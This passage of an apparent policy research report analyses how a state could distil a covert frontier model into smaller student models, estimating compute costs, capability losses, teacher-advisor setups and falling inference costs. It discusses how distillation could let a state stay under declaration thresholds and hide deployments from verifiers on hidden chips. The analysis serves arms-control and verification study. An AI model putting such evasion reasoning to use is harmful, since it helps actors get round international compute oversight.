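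student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the student would have done without a teacher. The law predicted results to within about 1%. It has no separate terms for the teacher's size or training data, because in these experiments they affected the results only through the teacher's loss.

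As N and D grow, the second term shrinks to zero and the student comes to match its teacher, including the teacher's faults. A model that learns from ordinary text isn't limited by a teacher, so with enough data direct training always catches up. Distillation is more efficient if the student's training budget stays below a threshold, which is higher for larger students, and if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Training a teacher just to produce one student wastes computation. The owner of a covert model meets the condition about the teacher, since it wanted the large model itself.

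Beyond some point, a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues revised this, finding that the effect depends on how much better the teacher has learned than the student can, and that size is only one cause of that difference. A student with more training data can make use of a stronger teacher.

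These experiments concern learning from ordinary text. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, looked for similar laws when the teacher grades the student's attempts. They paired students and teachers of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all 25 combinations and tested the students on mathematics problems. The 14-billion-parameter student's score rose with teacher size, from 77.7% with the smallest to 87.3% with the largest. The smallest student scored 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, its best result, and 37.7% with the largest. On average, a bigger teacher helped only until it was about as big as the student. Similarly, Thinking Machines found that its 8-billion-parameter student learned slightly better from an 8-billion-parameter teacher than from one four times the size.

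Students can also outperform their teachers. In every pair Bao and colleagues tested with a smaller teacher, the student scored higher than the teacher after distillation. An owner could therefore run compute-intensive reinforcement learning on a small specialist and then distill the skill into a larger model.

The reference teacher has 17 times as many active parameters as the student and 33 times as many in total, so the capacity gap is a real concern, though it probably doesn't rule out distillation at this ratio. The Qwen team used teachers of 32 and 235 billion parameters for students as small as 0.6 billion, and found that this worked better than putting each small model through the full training process. Bao and colleagues tested their law only on mathematics and with models that use all their parameters for every token, so it is unclear whether a sparse student counts as a 30-billion-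 or a 3-billion-parameter model under it. If the gap proved too wide, the owner could distil a medium-sized model first and use it as the teacher.

### The owner's advantage over an outside copier

Public debate about distillation mostly concerns firms that copy a competitor's model by sending it questions. Toner cites Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. How much this helped them is not publicly known. Toner considers distillation unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and stresses that it cannot copy a whole model. It mostly supplies training data for a model the copier still has to build.

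Outsiders distilling a model see only its outputs, while a developer distilling its own model can also use its probabilities and internal activations, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Companies also usually hide their models' full reasoning from customers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that some Chinese labs have tried to get around these restrictions because the hidden reasoning is so useful for training. Without the teacher's probabilities, an outsider can't grade a student's attempts token by token. Song and Zheng describe substitutes, such as training a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, but these judge whole answers and give the student less to learn from.

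The owner of a covert model has none of these problems. It has the parameters, so it can prune the teacher into a student, read the teacher's probabilities on any text and see all the teacher's reasoning, and nobody limits how many questions it asks. At 5,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens, which the 3,400 chips that trained the reference model could produce in under seven hours.

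Companies have built defences against distillation, such as monitoring accounts and hiding their models' reasoning, but these are irrelevant to a state that distils its own covert model. Copies made by outsiders are a poor guide to what such a state could achieve, because outsiders have less access to the original model.

### The one-off cost

Busbridge and colleagues calculate the compute used in distillation by adding the teacher's computation to the student's training compute. Calculating this total for the reference teacher and the student with 3 billion active parameters requires a few speeds and quantities.

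The teacher generates about 1,000 tokens a second on each H100. This is a conservative estimate, because nobody is waiting for the answers, so the owner can use larger batches. When the teacher only computes probabilities for existing text, it runs about as efficiently as in training and processes roughly 3,300 tokens a second.

The student's training speed can be estimated from a run by Raj and colleagues, who trained a model with 3.3 billion active parameters on 974 billion tokens in about 25,100 H200-hours. That is about 10,800 tokens a second per chip, rounded here to 10,000. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory.

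Two million mathematics problems come to about 30 billion tokens, judging by Thinking Machines' figures. Suppose the teacher writes 100 billion tokens, to cover other subjects as well, and the student trains on them three times. The student then writes 10 billion tokens of its own for the teacher to grade. That stage takes about 60 H100-days (days of work by one H100), close to the 75 GPU-days the Qwen team needed for its 8-billion-parameter student. A student that starts from scratch first trains on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, either directly or by matching the teacher's probabilities for every token.

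| Starting point | Teacher's work | Student's work | Total | Time on 3,400 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing small model | 1,200 H100-days | 400 H100-days | 1,600 H100-days | 11 hours |
| A new model trained directly on text | 1,200 H100-days | 12,000 H100-days | 13,000 H100-days | 4 days |
| A new model trained on the teacher's probabilities | 36,000 H100-days | 12,000 H100-days | 48,000 H100-days | 14 days |

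Training the reference teacher took 340,000 H100-days, so distillation adds between 0.5% and 14% to that total. OpenAI's figures suggest that the middle row is realistic. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller one, which is around 9,000 H100-days.

The last row is probably a poor use of computation. Most of it goes to running a very large teacher over 10 trillion tokens, and the same amount could train the student directly on another 30 trillion. Busbridge and colleagues found that direct training catches up when data are plentiful, so an owner would do better to train the student on ordinary text and use the teacher only for the later stages, or to use a smaller teacher throughout.

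More ambitious choices would take longer, but each step would still finish within two weeks on the 3,400 chips. If the teacher wrote a trillion tokens, ten times the assumed amount, the writing would take three and a half days. Training the student on 32 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for its smaller V4 model, would take 11 days. Reinforcement learning on the scale of the Qwen team's experiment would add about 750 GPU-days, or about five hours across all the chips.

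Real projects take longer than this estimate, partly because the work does not divide perfectly among thousands of chips. In each step of on-policy distillation, the student has to finish writing its answers before training can continue. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports 868 seconds per step on two of NVIDIA's B200 chips, most of it spent on the student's writing. At that pace, the 150 steps that Thinking Machines used would take a day and a half. More chips would shorten this, but each step would still take at least as long as the student needs to write its longest answer.

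Mistakes also add time. In one of Raj and colleagues' early runs, parameters that should have stayed fixed drifted by about 4%, and the model's score on a common-sense test fell almost to the level of guessing. If failed attempts and experiments tripled the computation, the middle row would take 12 days and the last row six weeks.

Distillation requires no new hardware, because the owner can distil the covert model on the chips that trained it before putting it to use. After a 100-day training run, this gives verifiers a few more days or weeks to find a hidden training cluster, but nothing new to look for. The same 3,400 chips could then run about 1.1 million copies of the student instead of 68,000 of the teacher, provided the student uses the chips as efficiently as the teacher does.

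In the middle case, a state that trained the teacher on declared chips would have to misuse them for about 4% more chip time. The same work would take 26 days on only 500 hidden chips. The student's training run is also small, at about 2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fiftieth of the teacher's. A declaration rule like Daley's could require the state to declare the teacher's training run but not the student's, which would be far below the threshold.

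## What a distilled model keeps and what it loses

A hidden cluster can run far more copies of a student model than of its teacher, but that helps the state only if the student can still do the tasks that justified the risk of training a covert model. Small models keep most of their teachers' scores on examinations and routine computer work. They lose more on rare facts, long tasks and problems at the limit of the teacher's ability, which may be what the state wanted the model for.

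### How far small models trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any size. The largest card it considered, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 and could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter. Epoch fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured how many months apart the lines were.

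| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Examination questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite that includes both tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The long lag on LM Arena, where people ask their own questions, fits this warning, although small models were catching up fastest there.

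The example student, with 30 billion parameters, would fit on such a card. Most of Epoch's small models came from companies that had no access to a frontier teacher's parameters, so the owner of a covert model might do better. But the example student is sparse, and Epoch notes that sparse models do worse than non-sparse ones of the same total size.

The lag suggests that a state running only students gives up 6 to 12 months of progress at the industry's pace in those years. If the covert teacher is 18 months ahead of the models that rivals may legally run, its students are still ahead. With a lead of only six months, the students are no better than the rivals' large models, and the state has gained little except models that need less compute to run.

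In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into existing Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, and the smaller models lost more of R1's ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, compares their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
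| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student has 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the 671 billion in its teacher, R1. On MATH, the student achieved 95% of R1's score. On GPQA, where guessing among the four answers to each question earns 25%, the student's margin above guessing was only about half of R1's.

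These students are now mainly of historical interest. In July 2025, six months after R1, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It scored 71% on GPQA in Epoch's data, roughly matching R1 with a twelfth of the active parameters.

### Small and large models of the same family in 2026

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in data and method. In May 2026 Epoch AI published scores on its Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters (3 billion active) scored 144.9, and the version with 397 billion (17 billion active) scored 146.1. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the index shows no clear difference between the two models.

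The scores in OpenAI's family are further apart, at 156.1 for GPT-5.4, 148.7 for its mini version and 146.2 for its nano version. The mini version scored slightly below GPT-5, which was seven months older, and the nano version slightly below o3, which was eleven months older. These gaps are close to the lag in the gaming-card study, though OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models.

On agentic work, where a model uses tools to complete a task in many steps, the gap depends on how hard the task is. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% and Luna, which the technology news site The Decoder describes as the budget option, scored 84.3%, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026).

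DeepSeek's V4 family shows the effect of difficulty more fully. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active. DeepSeek trained both the same way on about the same amount of text, so they differ mainly in size. The first four rows below come from *DeepSeek-V4* and the rest from later tests in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

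| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Flash as a share of Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 88.1% | 90.1% | 98% |
| SWE Verified (fixing software bugs) | 79.0% | 80.6% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 56.9% | 67.9% | 84% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 34.1% | 57.9% | 59% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (expert scientific tasks) | 7.0% | 12.4% | 56% |
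| SEC-Bench Pro (software security) | 30.9% | 56.4% | 55% |
| ExploitGym (exploiting software flaws) | 1.8% | 5.4% | 33% |

The scores in the last row are so low that their ratio depends on a handful of tasks, so it is only a rough guide. Still, someone who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that the small model had lost almost nothing. The example student could lose considerably more than Flash, because it is 33 times smaller than its teacher, while Flash is less than six times smaller than Pro in total size.

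Better training can make up for much of this. DeepSeek's next small model, V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active. It beat V4-Pro on the three hardest tests in the table, scoring 62.8% on SEC-Bench Pro, 15.3% on ExploitGym and 31.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. DeepSeek kept the same methods for the final stages of training but changed the data, using far more automatically generated tasks. Part of V4-Flash's weakness therefore came from its training, not its size. But Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 51.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and DeepSeek cautions that close benchmark scores do not mean its model matches the leading systems on the hardest work.

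### Why rare facts disappear

A model can't work out the founding year of a small museum from other knowledge, so it has to memorize the year. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that this takes about 9 bits, even if the model already roughly knows the era. Models have limited capacity for such facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) put the total capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

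At 2 bits per parameter, the reference teacher can store 2 trillion bits and the student 60 billion, or 3% as much. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 14 billion bits would exceed the content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The student therefore still has room for common knowledge, but it loses facts that appear only a few times in the training text.

Li tested 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on up to 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of the model's size. Models now need far fewer parameters for reasoning and similar skills than they used to, and by one estimate the size needed for a given score halves roughly every three and a half months. Li found no such trend for obscure facts across 100 models with known release dates. So better training improves a small model's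 reasoning without increasing the number of facts it can store.

This loss affects the deployment footprint less than it might seem, because recall depends more on total parameters than on active ones, while the cost of a large deployment depends mainly on active ones. An owner could give the student 300 billion parameters and still use only 3 billion for each token. This larger student would fit in one eight-chip server and, with large enough batches, cost little more per token than the smaller one. DeepSeek has already moved in this direction by adding 196 billion parameters to V4.1-Flash as a memory that the model uses sparingly.

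The owner can also let the student search a library of documents, which requires disk storage rather than AI chips. But search doesn't fully close the gap. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, V4-Flash scored 73.2% and V4-Pro 83.4%. To search well, a model needs enough background knowledge to choose what to look for.

### Why students fail on long and unfamiliar tasks

Distillation makes the student resemble the teacher on the training examples but puts little constraint on the student's behaviour elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls this a lossy projection. The abilities most at risk are ones that a single benchmark score barely measures, such as recovering from mistakes or recognising uncertainty. Wang cites a study of distilled models for computer code in which attacks designed to mislead them reduced the students'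 performance by up to 285% more than the teachers'. Because Wang's position paper is a collection of such cases, it shows that these losses occur but not how common they are.

*aiXamine* (2026) offers an explanation for why students that only imitate are brittle. If the training data contain one teacher answer per question, the loss is lowest when the student gives that exact wording a probability of 100%. In the earlier fever example, "virus" would get 100% and "bacterium" 0%. When a task then differs slightly from the examples, the student has few alternatives to fall back on. R1's students had this weakness because DeepSeek never had the teacher grade the students' attempts. The owner of a covert model can avoid part of the problem by including that grading phase or by training on many different answers to each question.

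Student models may also answer questions they should decline. According to *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended. In a long task, later steps then build on any wrong guess.

Small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot undo a mistake, completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 98% per step, the completion rate falls to 13%. A one-step exam question would hardly distinguish the two models. Completion rates are higher in real tasks because models can notice and correct errors, but Wang considers this one of the abilities at risk.

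Average scores also don't show how reliably a model repeats a success. If V4-Flash had the same 56.9% chance on every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, it would succeed three times in a row on 18% of them, compared with 31% for V4-Pro. The true figures are probably higher for both, because models tend to succeed almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others. A state that wanted to leave the model working unattended would care more about these figures than the average.

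Where a program can check the result, the owner can run the student several times and keep a result that passes. V4-Flash costs about a quarter as much per token as V4-Pro, so on ExploitGym it could make three or four attempts for the price of one V4-Pro attempt. If the attempts were independent, that would be enough to close the gap. Retrying wouldn't help if the student failed the same tasks every time because it lacked the ability to do them.

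Extra attempts and longer reasoning also reduce the savings from distillation. Increasing V4.1-Flash's effort setting from a quarter of its maximum to the maximum raised its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, but the model wrote about 2.5 times as much text. If the example student needed 2.5 times as much text as its teacher, it would need a seventh as many chips as the teacher instead of a seventeenth. If it needed 17 attempts at each task, it would need as many chips as the teacher.

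### The argument for a minimum size

In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain argues that models below some number of parameters are probably too small for strong general agentic abilities, however well their developers distil them. He adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. Ho would likewise be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller kept its teacher's full range of abilities.

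A minimum size is plausible because a general agent needs many abilities, which must all share the same parameters. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out skills such as reasoning and tool use, and those that handle language. Better training reduces the number of parameters needed for skills and language, but can't reduce it to zero.

Neither Denain nor Ho offers an experiment that locates the minimum size. Small models have repeatedly done things that once took much larger ones, and judging by the Qwen models, 3 billion active parameters seem to be enough for much of what frontier models did in 2025. However, a covert model is valuable for tasks that permitted models can't do, and the minimum for those tasks could be much higher. Nobody outside the state could measure that minimum without the teacher model.

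### Students trained for one job

A general student divides its capacity among everything the teacher can do. A state that wants a model for only one job, such as finding flaws in software, can leave out medicine, law, history and most languages. Ho expects much bigger savings for narrow abilities than for broad ones. For example, R1's smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH, where a limited stock of methods solves most problems, but did little better than guessing on the science questions.

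A narrow student might have only 1 billion parameters, all of them active. It could store 2 billion bits of facts, which is plausibly enough for one technical speciality. About seven times as much would exceed Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Running 10,000 copies would take 10 chips, by the formula for the reference deployment.

Some jobs are narrow in subject but still demand broad abilities. To find an unknown software flaw, a model has to explore a large program, form hypotheses and test them over a long session, which is close to general agentic work. Exploiting a flaw with a published fix doesn't require this search, because the fix shows where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update.

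The evidence on security work fits this distinction. Epoch puts the best open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability, compared with 4 months in general, and V4-Flash trailed V4-Pro most on the security tests. V4.1-Flash then overtook V4-Pro on those tests with a third of the parameters, so a state with enough practice tasks for one job could probably train a model much smaller than a general student. It is unknown how much smaller that model could be for work that takes hours of exploration.

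### Why discovery is hard to pass on

A state might want a covert model because the model can occasionally solve problems that nobody has solved before. This ability is the hardest to distil, partly because examples are so scarce. If the teacher succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and writes 50,000 tokens per attempt, the 100 billion tokens in the earlier cost estimate would contain 2 million attempts but only 2,000 successes. Thinking Machines used 200 times as many examples just to teach its student competition mathematics. The owner would also have to recognise the successes, which is easy for a computer-checked proof but may take months of laboratory work for a new material.

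Having the teacher grade the student's attempts doesn't solve this. On a problem that the teacher nearly always fails, the words it grades highly usually lead to another failure, so the student learns the teacher's unsuccessful habits too.

A student that closely matches its teacher may still lose most of the teacher's successes. If a discovery takes 20 unusual choices in a row, and the student gives each one 80% of the probability the teacher gives it, the student succeeds about 1% as often (0.8^20). It would need 87 times as many attempts. Even if each attempt took a seventeenth of the compute, the student would use five times as much compute per discovery. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a student that looks nearly as good on ordinary tasks could be less efficient than its teacher for research. Discoveries may also depend on connecting obscure facts, which small models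 are the least likely to store.

A round of reinforcement learning after distillation can help on tasks where a program checks the results. Ho points out that developers usually need large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task, and that distillation alone is unlikely to be enough.

A discovery is much easier to pass on than the ability to make it. Once the teacher model has found a new method, student models can read a description of it or train on worked examples. A state could therefore use a few copies of the teacher for research and many students to apply the results.

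### A few teachers among many students

The same division of labour works within a single task. Many steps of a long task are mechanical, such as opening files or running a program, and a student can do them while the teacher handles the difficult ones. Anthropic sells an arrangement in which a small model does the work and consults a large one when it reaches a decision it can't resolve. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% on BrowseComp alone and 41.2% with the larger Opus 4.6 as its advisor.

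Pairs of stronger models come closer to the large model's performance. The Decoder reported that Sonnet 5, which asked Fable 5 for advice about once per task, reached about 92% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, at 63% of the cost. When Fable 5 instead planned the work and delegated the parts to copies of Sonnet 5, together they reached 96% of Fable 5's own score on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost.

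According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the advisor typically writes 1,400 to 1,800 tokens per consultation, including its reasoning. If a student writes 50,000 tokens on a task and asks for help once, the teacher writes about 3% of the total. But the advisor also reads the full record of the work so far, which can take more compute than writing its reply. The reference teacher reads about three times as fast as it writes, so having it read everything the students write takes nearly a third as many chips as having it write everything. The owner can reduce this reading by having students send summaries, but these may leave out the detail that matters.

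The table applies these figures to the reference deployment. It counts only text that the models write themselves, and not documents or program output.

| Arrangement | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies | Copies that 3,400 hidden chips can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher only | 500 H100s | 50,000 H100s | 68,000 |
| Students; teacher writes 20% and reads everything | 250 H100s | 25,000 H100s | 140,000 |
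| Students; teacher writes 3% and reads everything | 190 H100s | 19,000 H100s | 180,000 |
| Students; teacher writes 3% and reads summaries a tenth as long | 60 H100s | 6,000 H100s | 580,000 |
| Students only | 30 H100s | 3,000 H100s | 1,100,000 |

If a million students needed the teacher's help, a state with 3,400 hidden chips would need roughly 2,600 to 21,600 more. Newer designs use less compute for reading. V4.1-Flash activates only half as many parameters when it reads as when it writes, and a teacher built that way would need about 12,000 chips instead of the 19,000 in the third row.

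The arrangement also depends on the student consulting its advisor at the right time. Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 often failed to consult its advisor, and that a short reminder raised the share of tasks it completed by about 7 percentage points. On tasks where a model would normally have consulted the advisor only after seven or more turns, an early reminder was associated with scores 3 to 4 points lower, probably because the model had not yet gathered enough information for the advice to be useful.

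Anthropic's documentation describes the arrangement as a weaker fit for work where every turn needs the large model's full capability. Research at the limit of the teacher's ability may be that kind of work, and if so, the state would have to run the teacher throughout.

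## How fast the cost of running a given capability falls

Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to run a covert model, with some loss of ability. Developers also reduce the compute needed for inference in many smaller ways, and these reductions accumulate from year to year. A deployment that needs a new data centre when a state signs an agreement may fit on the state's hidden chips a few years later, even if the state never gets another chip.

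Most of the techniques change a term in the earlier formula for large deployments: the tokens written, the active parameters, the chip's operations per second, or the achieved fraction (the share of that speed used for useful arithmetic). Others reduce the memory needed for the parameters and KV caches, and that memory sets the minimum number of chips.

### Smaller numbers and fewer of them

Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, so the chip can fetch them faster. If the chip's arithmetic units can work with the shorter numbers, it also performs more operations per second. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) measured small models on a range of chips. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use to about a third, and each step down in precision lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. A larger model at 4 bits usually beat a smaller one at 16.

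The reference model already uses 8 bits, so it already has part of this gain. At 4 bits it would take up 500 GB and fit in one eight-chip server instead of two. But H100s have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so a large deployment, which depends more on arithmetic, would gain much less. Going below 4 bits requires special training to preserve accuracy, and few chips support such low precision.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of AI service prices, credits DeepSeek-V3's sparse design with an 18-fold cut in computation per token. This figure is relative to a non-sparse model of the same total size, which would probably be more capable, so the saving at equal capability is smaller.

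The reference model is already about as sparse as DeepSeek-V3. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) suspect that experts stop being useful below some critical size. In their data, non-sparse models were still the cheapest way to get the lowest scores. If they are right, a student with only 3 billion active parameters has less room than its teacher for further division into smaller experts.

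### Smaller caches

Compressing the KV cache matters more after distillation than before it. DeepSeek-V3's design uses about 70 kilobytes of cache per token, a little above Erdil's estimate of 60. At 70 kilobytes, 10,000 copies with 5,000 tokens of context each need 3,500 GB of cache. That would fill about 44 H100s, although the student's arithmetic needs only 30. At the 890 bytes per token of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same copies need only 45 GB of cache, which fits on one H100. An owner who wants the full saving from a small student therefore has to design it with a compact cache.

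Developers can shrink the cache by storing its numbers with fewer bits, or by having several parts of the model share one set of them. Some models replace part of the cache with a store of fixed size. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of chips and software for running coding agents, describes this design in one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. With sparse attention, a related technique, the model uses only selected parts of the earlier text for each new token, which reduces the time spent reading the cache.

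Further gains from storing the cache with fewer bits may be small. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), the error of one recent method, TurboQuant, is already close to the theoretical minimum.

Servers can also move caches off the AI chip into ordinary memory. Quilici and colleagues report that adding this ability to the serving software vLLM for DeepSeek-V4 raised output by 82% compared with recomputing text that no longer fitted on the chip. On H200s, however, heavy use of ordinary memory made responses unreasonably slow as the number of users grew.

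### Keeping the chips busy

Batching raises the achieved fraction. Saad-Falcon and colleagues got 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule from Nvidia's B200 when it processed 64 requests at once as when it processed one at a time. The estimate of 500 chips for 10,000 copies assumes large batches, so it already includes most of this gain.

Better serving software can still increase output. Quilici and colleagues tested chips and software on recorded sessions of coding agents, and describe the improvements that followed. One change to SGLang, another widely used serving program, raised output by 27% by stopping it from compiling new code for each length of text. Another change made servers pause more often while reading new requests so that they could continue writing answers. This raised output by 141%, but increased the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. The longer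 wait might not matter to a state that leaves agents working for days, though a paying customer would object to it.

Gains this large partly reflect how badly the software handled long agent sessions before, so developers can't repeat them indefinitely. The reference deployment's achieved fraction is 5% and can't exceed 100%, so this term can yield at most a factor of 20.

Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens each time the chip reads the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a small model drafts four tokens and the large one accepts each with a probability of 80%. Each pass then yields 3.4 tokens on average, including one that the large model generates itself. But the large model must process five positions per pass, so it does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as it would without drafting. The technique therefore helps most when chips are waiting for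 memory, and may not help at all when a large batch already keeps their arithmetic units busy.

Speculative decoding can make a big difference in the right conditions. Kimi K3 is too big for a single B200 server, and for a time vLLM could not combine speculative decoding with the method it used to split the model between servers. Quilici and colleagues blame this limitation for the B200's very poor early results with that model.

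### Fewer tokens per task

Shorter reasoning doesn't change how many chips a copy needs while it is writing. But each copy finishes its task sooner, so fewer copies can do the same work.

Denain of Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at a low effort setting. The cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. If the higher price reflects a larger model, extra computation per token offset some of the saving in tokens.

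Further reductions may be possible. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that current training methods explicitly reward correct answers but not short ones. But Denain notes that harder tasks often inherently need more steps. An agent that needs a program's output before it can continue can't avoid running the program and reading the result by thinking more concisely.

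### Newer chips

New chips raise the number of operations per second, usually by more than they raise power use. According to Epoch AI, energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year (*AI energy use*), and performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (*Trends in AI*).

Rated arithmetic speed understates how much new chips improve inference, because they also have more and faster memory. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300, using 4-bit numbers, gave 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100 on the Qwen3.5 model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

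### The measured rates

Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct estimate by measuring how fast the price of a fixed benchmark score falls. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted a trend using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

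On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics it fell by a factor of 11.7, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. For software engineering there were only 13 data points, too few to show that the price fell at all. The overall estimate is a fall of 5 to 10 times a year.

A second version of the analysis used open-weight models to isolate technical progress. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The price fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for the science questions and 4.7 for mathematics. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the yearly factors were about 3.2 and 3.3.

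This threefold rate applies to the best models available. Across all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted price of a given GPQA score did not fall measurably. The threefold rate is still the better guide to what a state could do, because the state can choose the most efficient model and methods.

How fast prices fell also depended on the level of ability. The price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. A capability seems to be expensive when it first appears, and its price seems to fall fastest soon afterwards. A newly trained covert model would be at that early stage.

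The FrontierMath example is equivalent to a fivefold fall in cost per year, including the effect of newer hardware, but it is based on only one pair of models.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared the best small model and chip of 2023 with those of 2025 and found that accuracy per watt had risen 5.3-fold. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1-fold gain as similar to their own annual rate, but it covers two years, so the annual gain is about 1.8-fold.

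The factor of 3.1 is the ratio between two success rates, 23.2% of queries in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025, so it does not measure how much less energy a model now needs to match the 2023 level. Progress was much slower on the hardest reasoning problems, where small models still failed on 95% of problems at the most difficult level.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines an inference estimate based on work by Gundlach and colleagues with three estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient. The result is a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli notes that published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

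Du found much less progress in 2025 than in 2024. An index that compares models' quality with their prices rose about fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% during 2025. But Du uses the price per token, so the index doesn't count any saving from shorter answers.

| Estimate | Period | Improvement per year | Includes newer chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, best models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times | Yes |
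| Gundlach and colleagues, best open-weight models | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 3 times | No |
| Epoch AI, one score on FrontierMath | April to December 2025 | About 5 times | Yes |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, accuracy per watt | 2023 to 2025 | 1.8 times | No |
| Tadepalli, pooled estimate | Various | 2.5 times (1.5 to 7.5) | No |
| Epoch AI, energy efficiency of chips | Long-run trend | 1.4 times | Chips only |

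### Why prices are a poor measure of hardware

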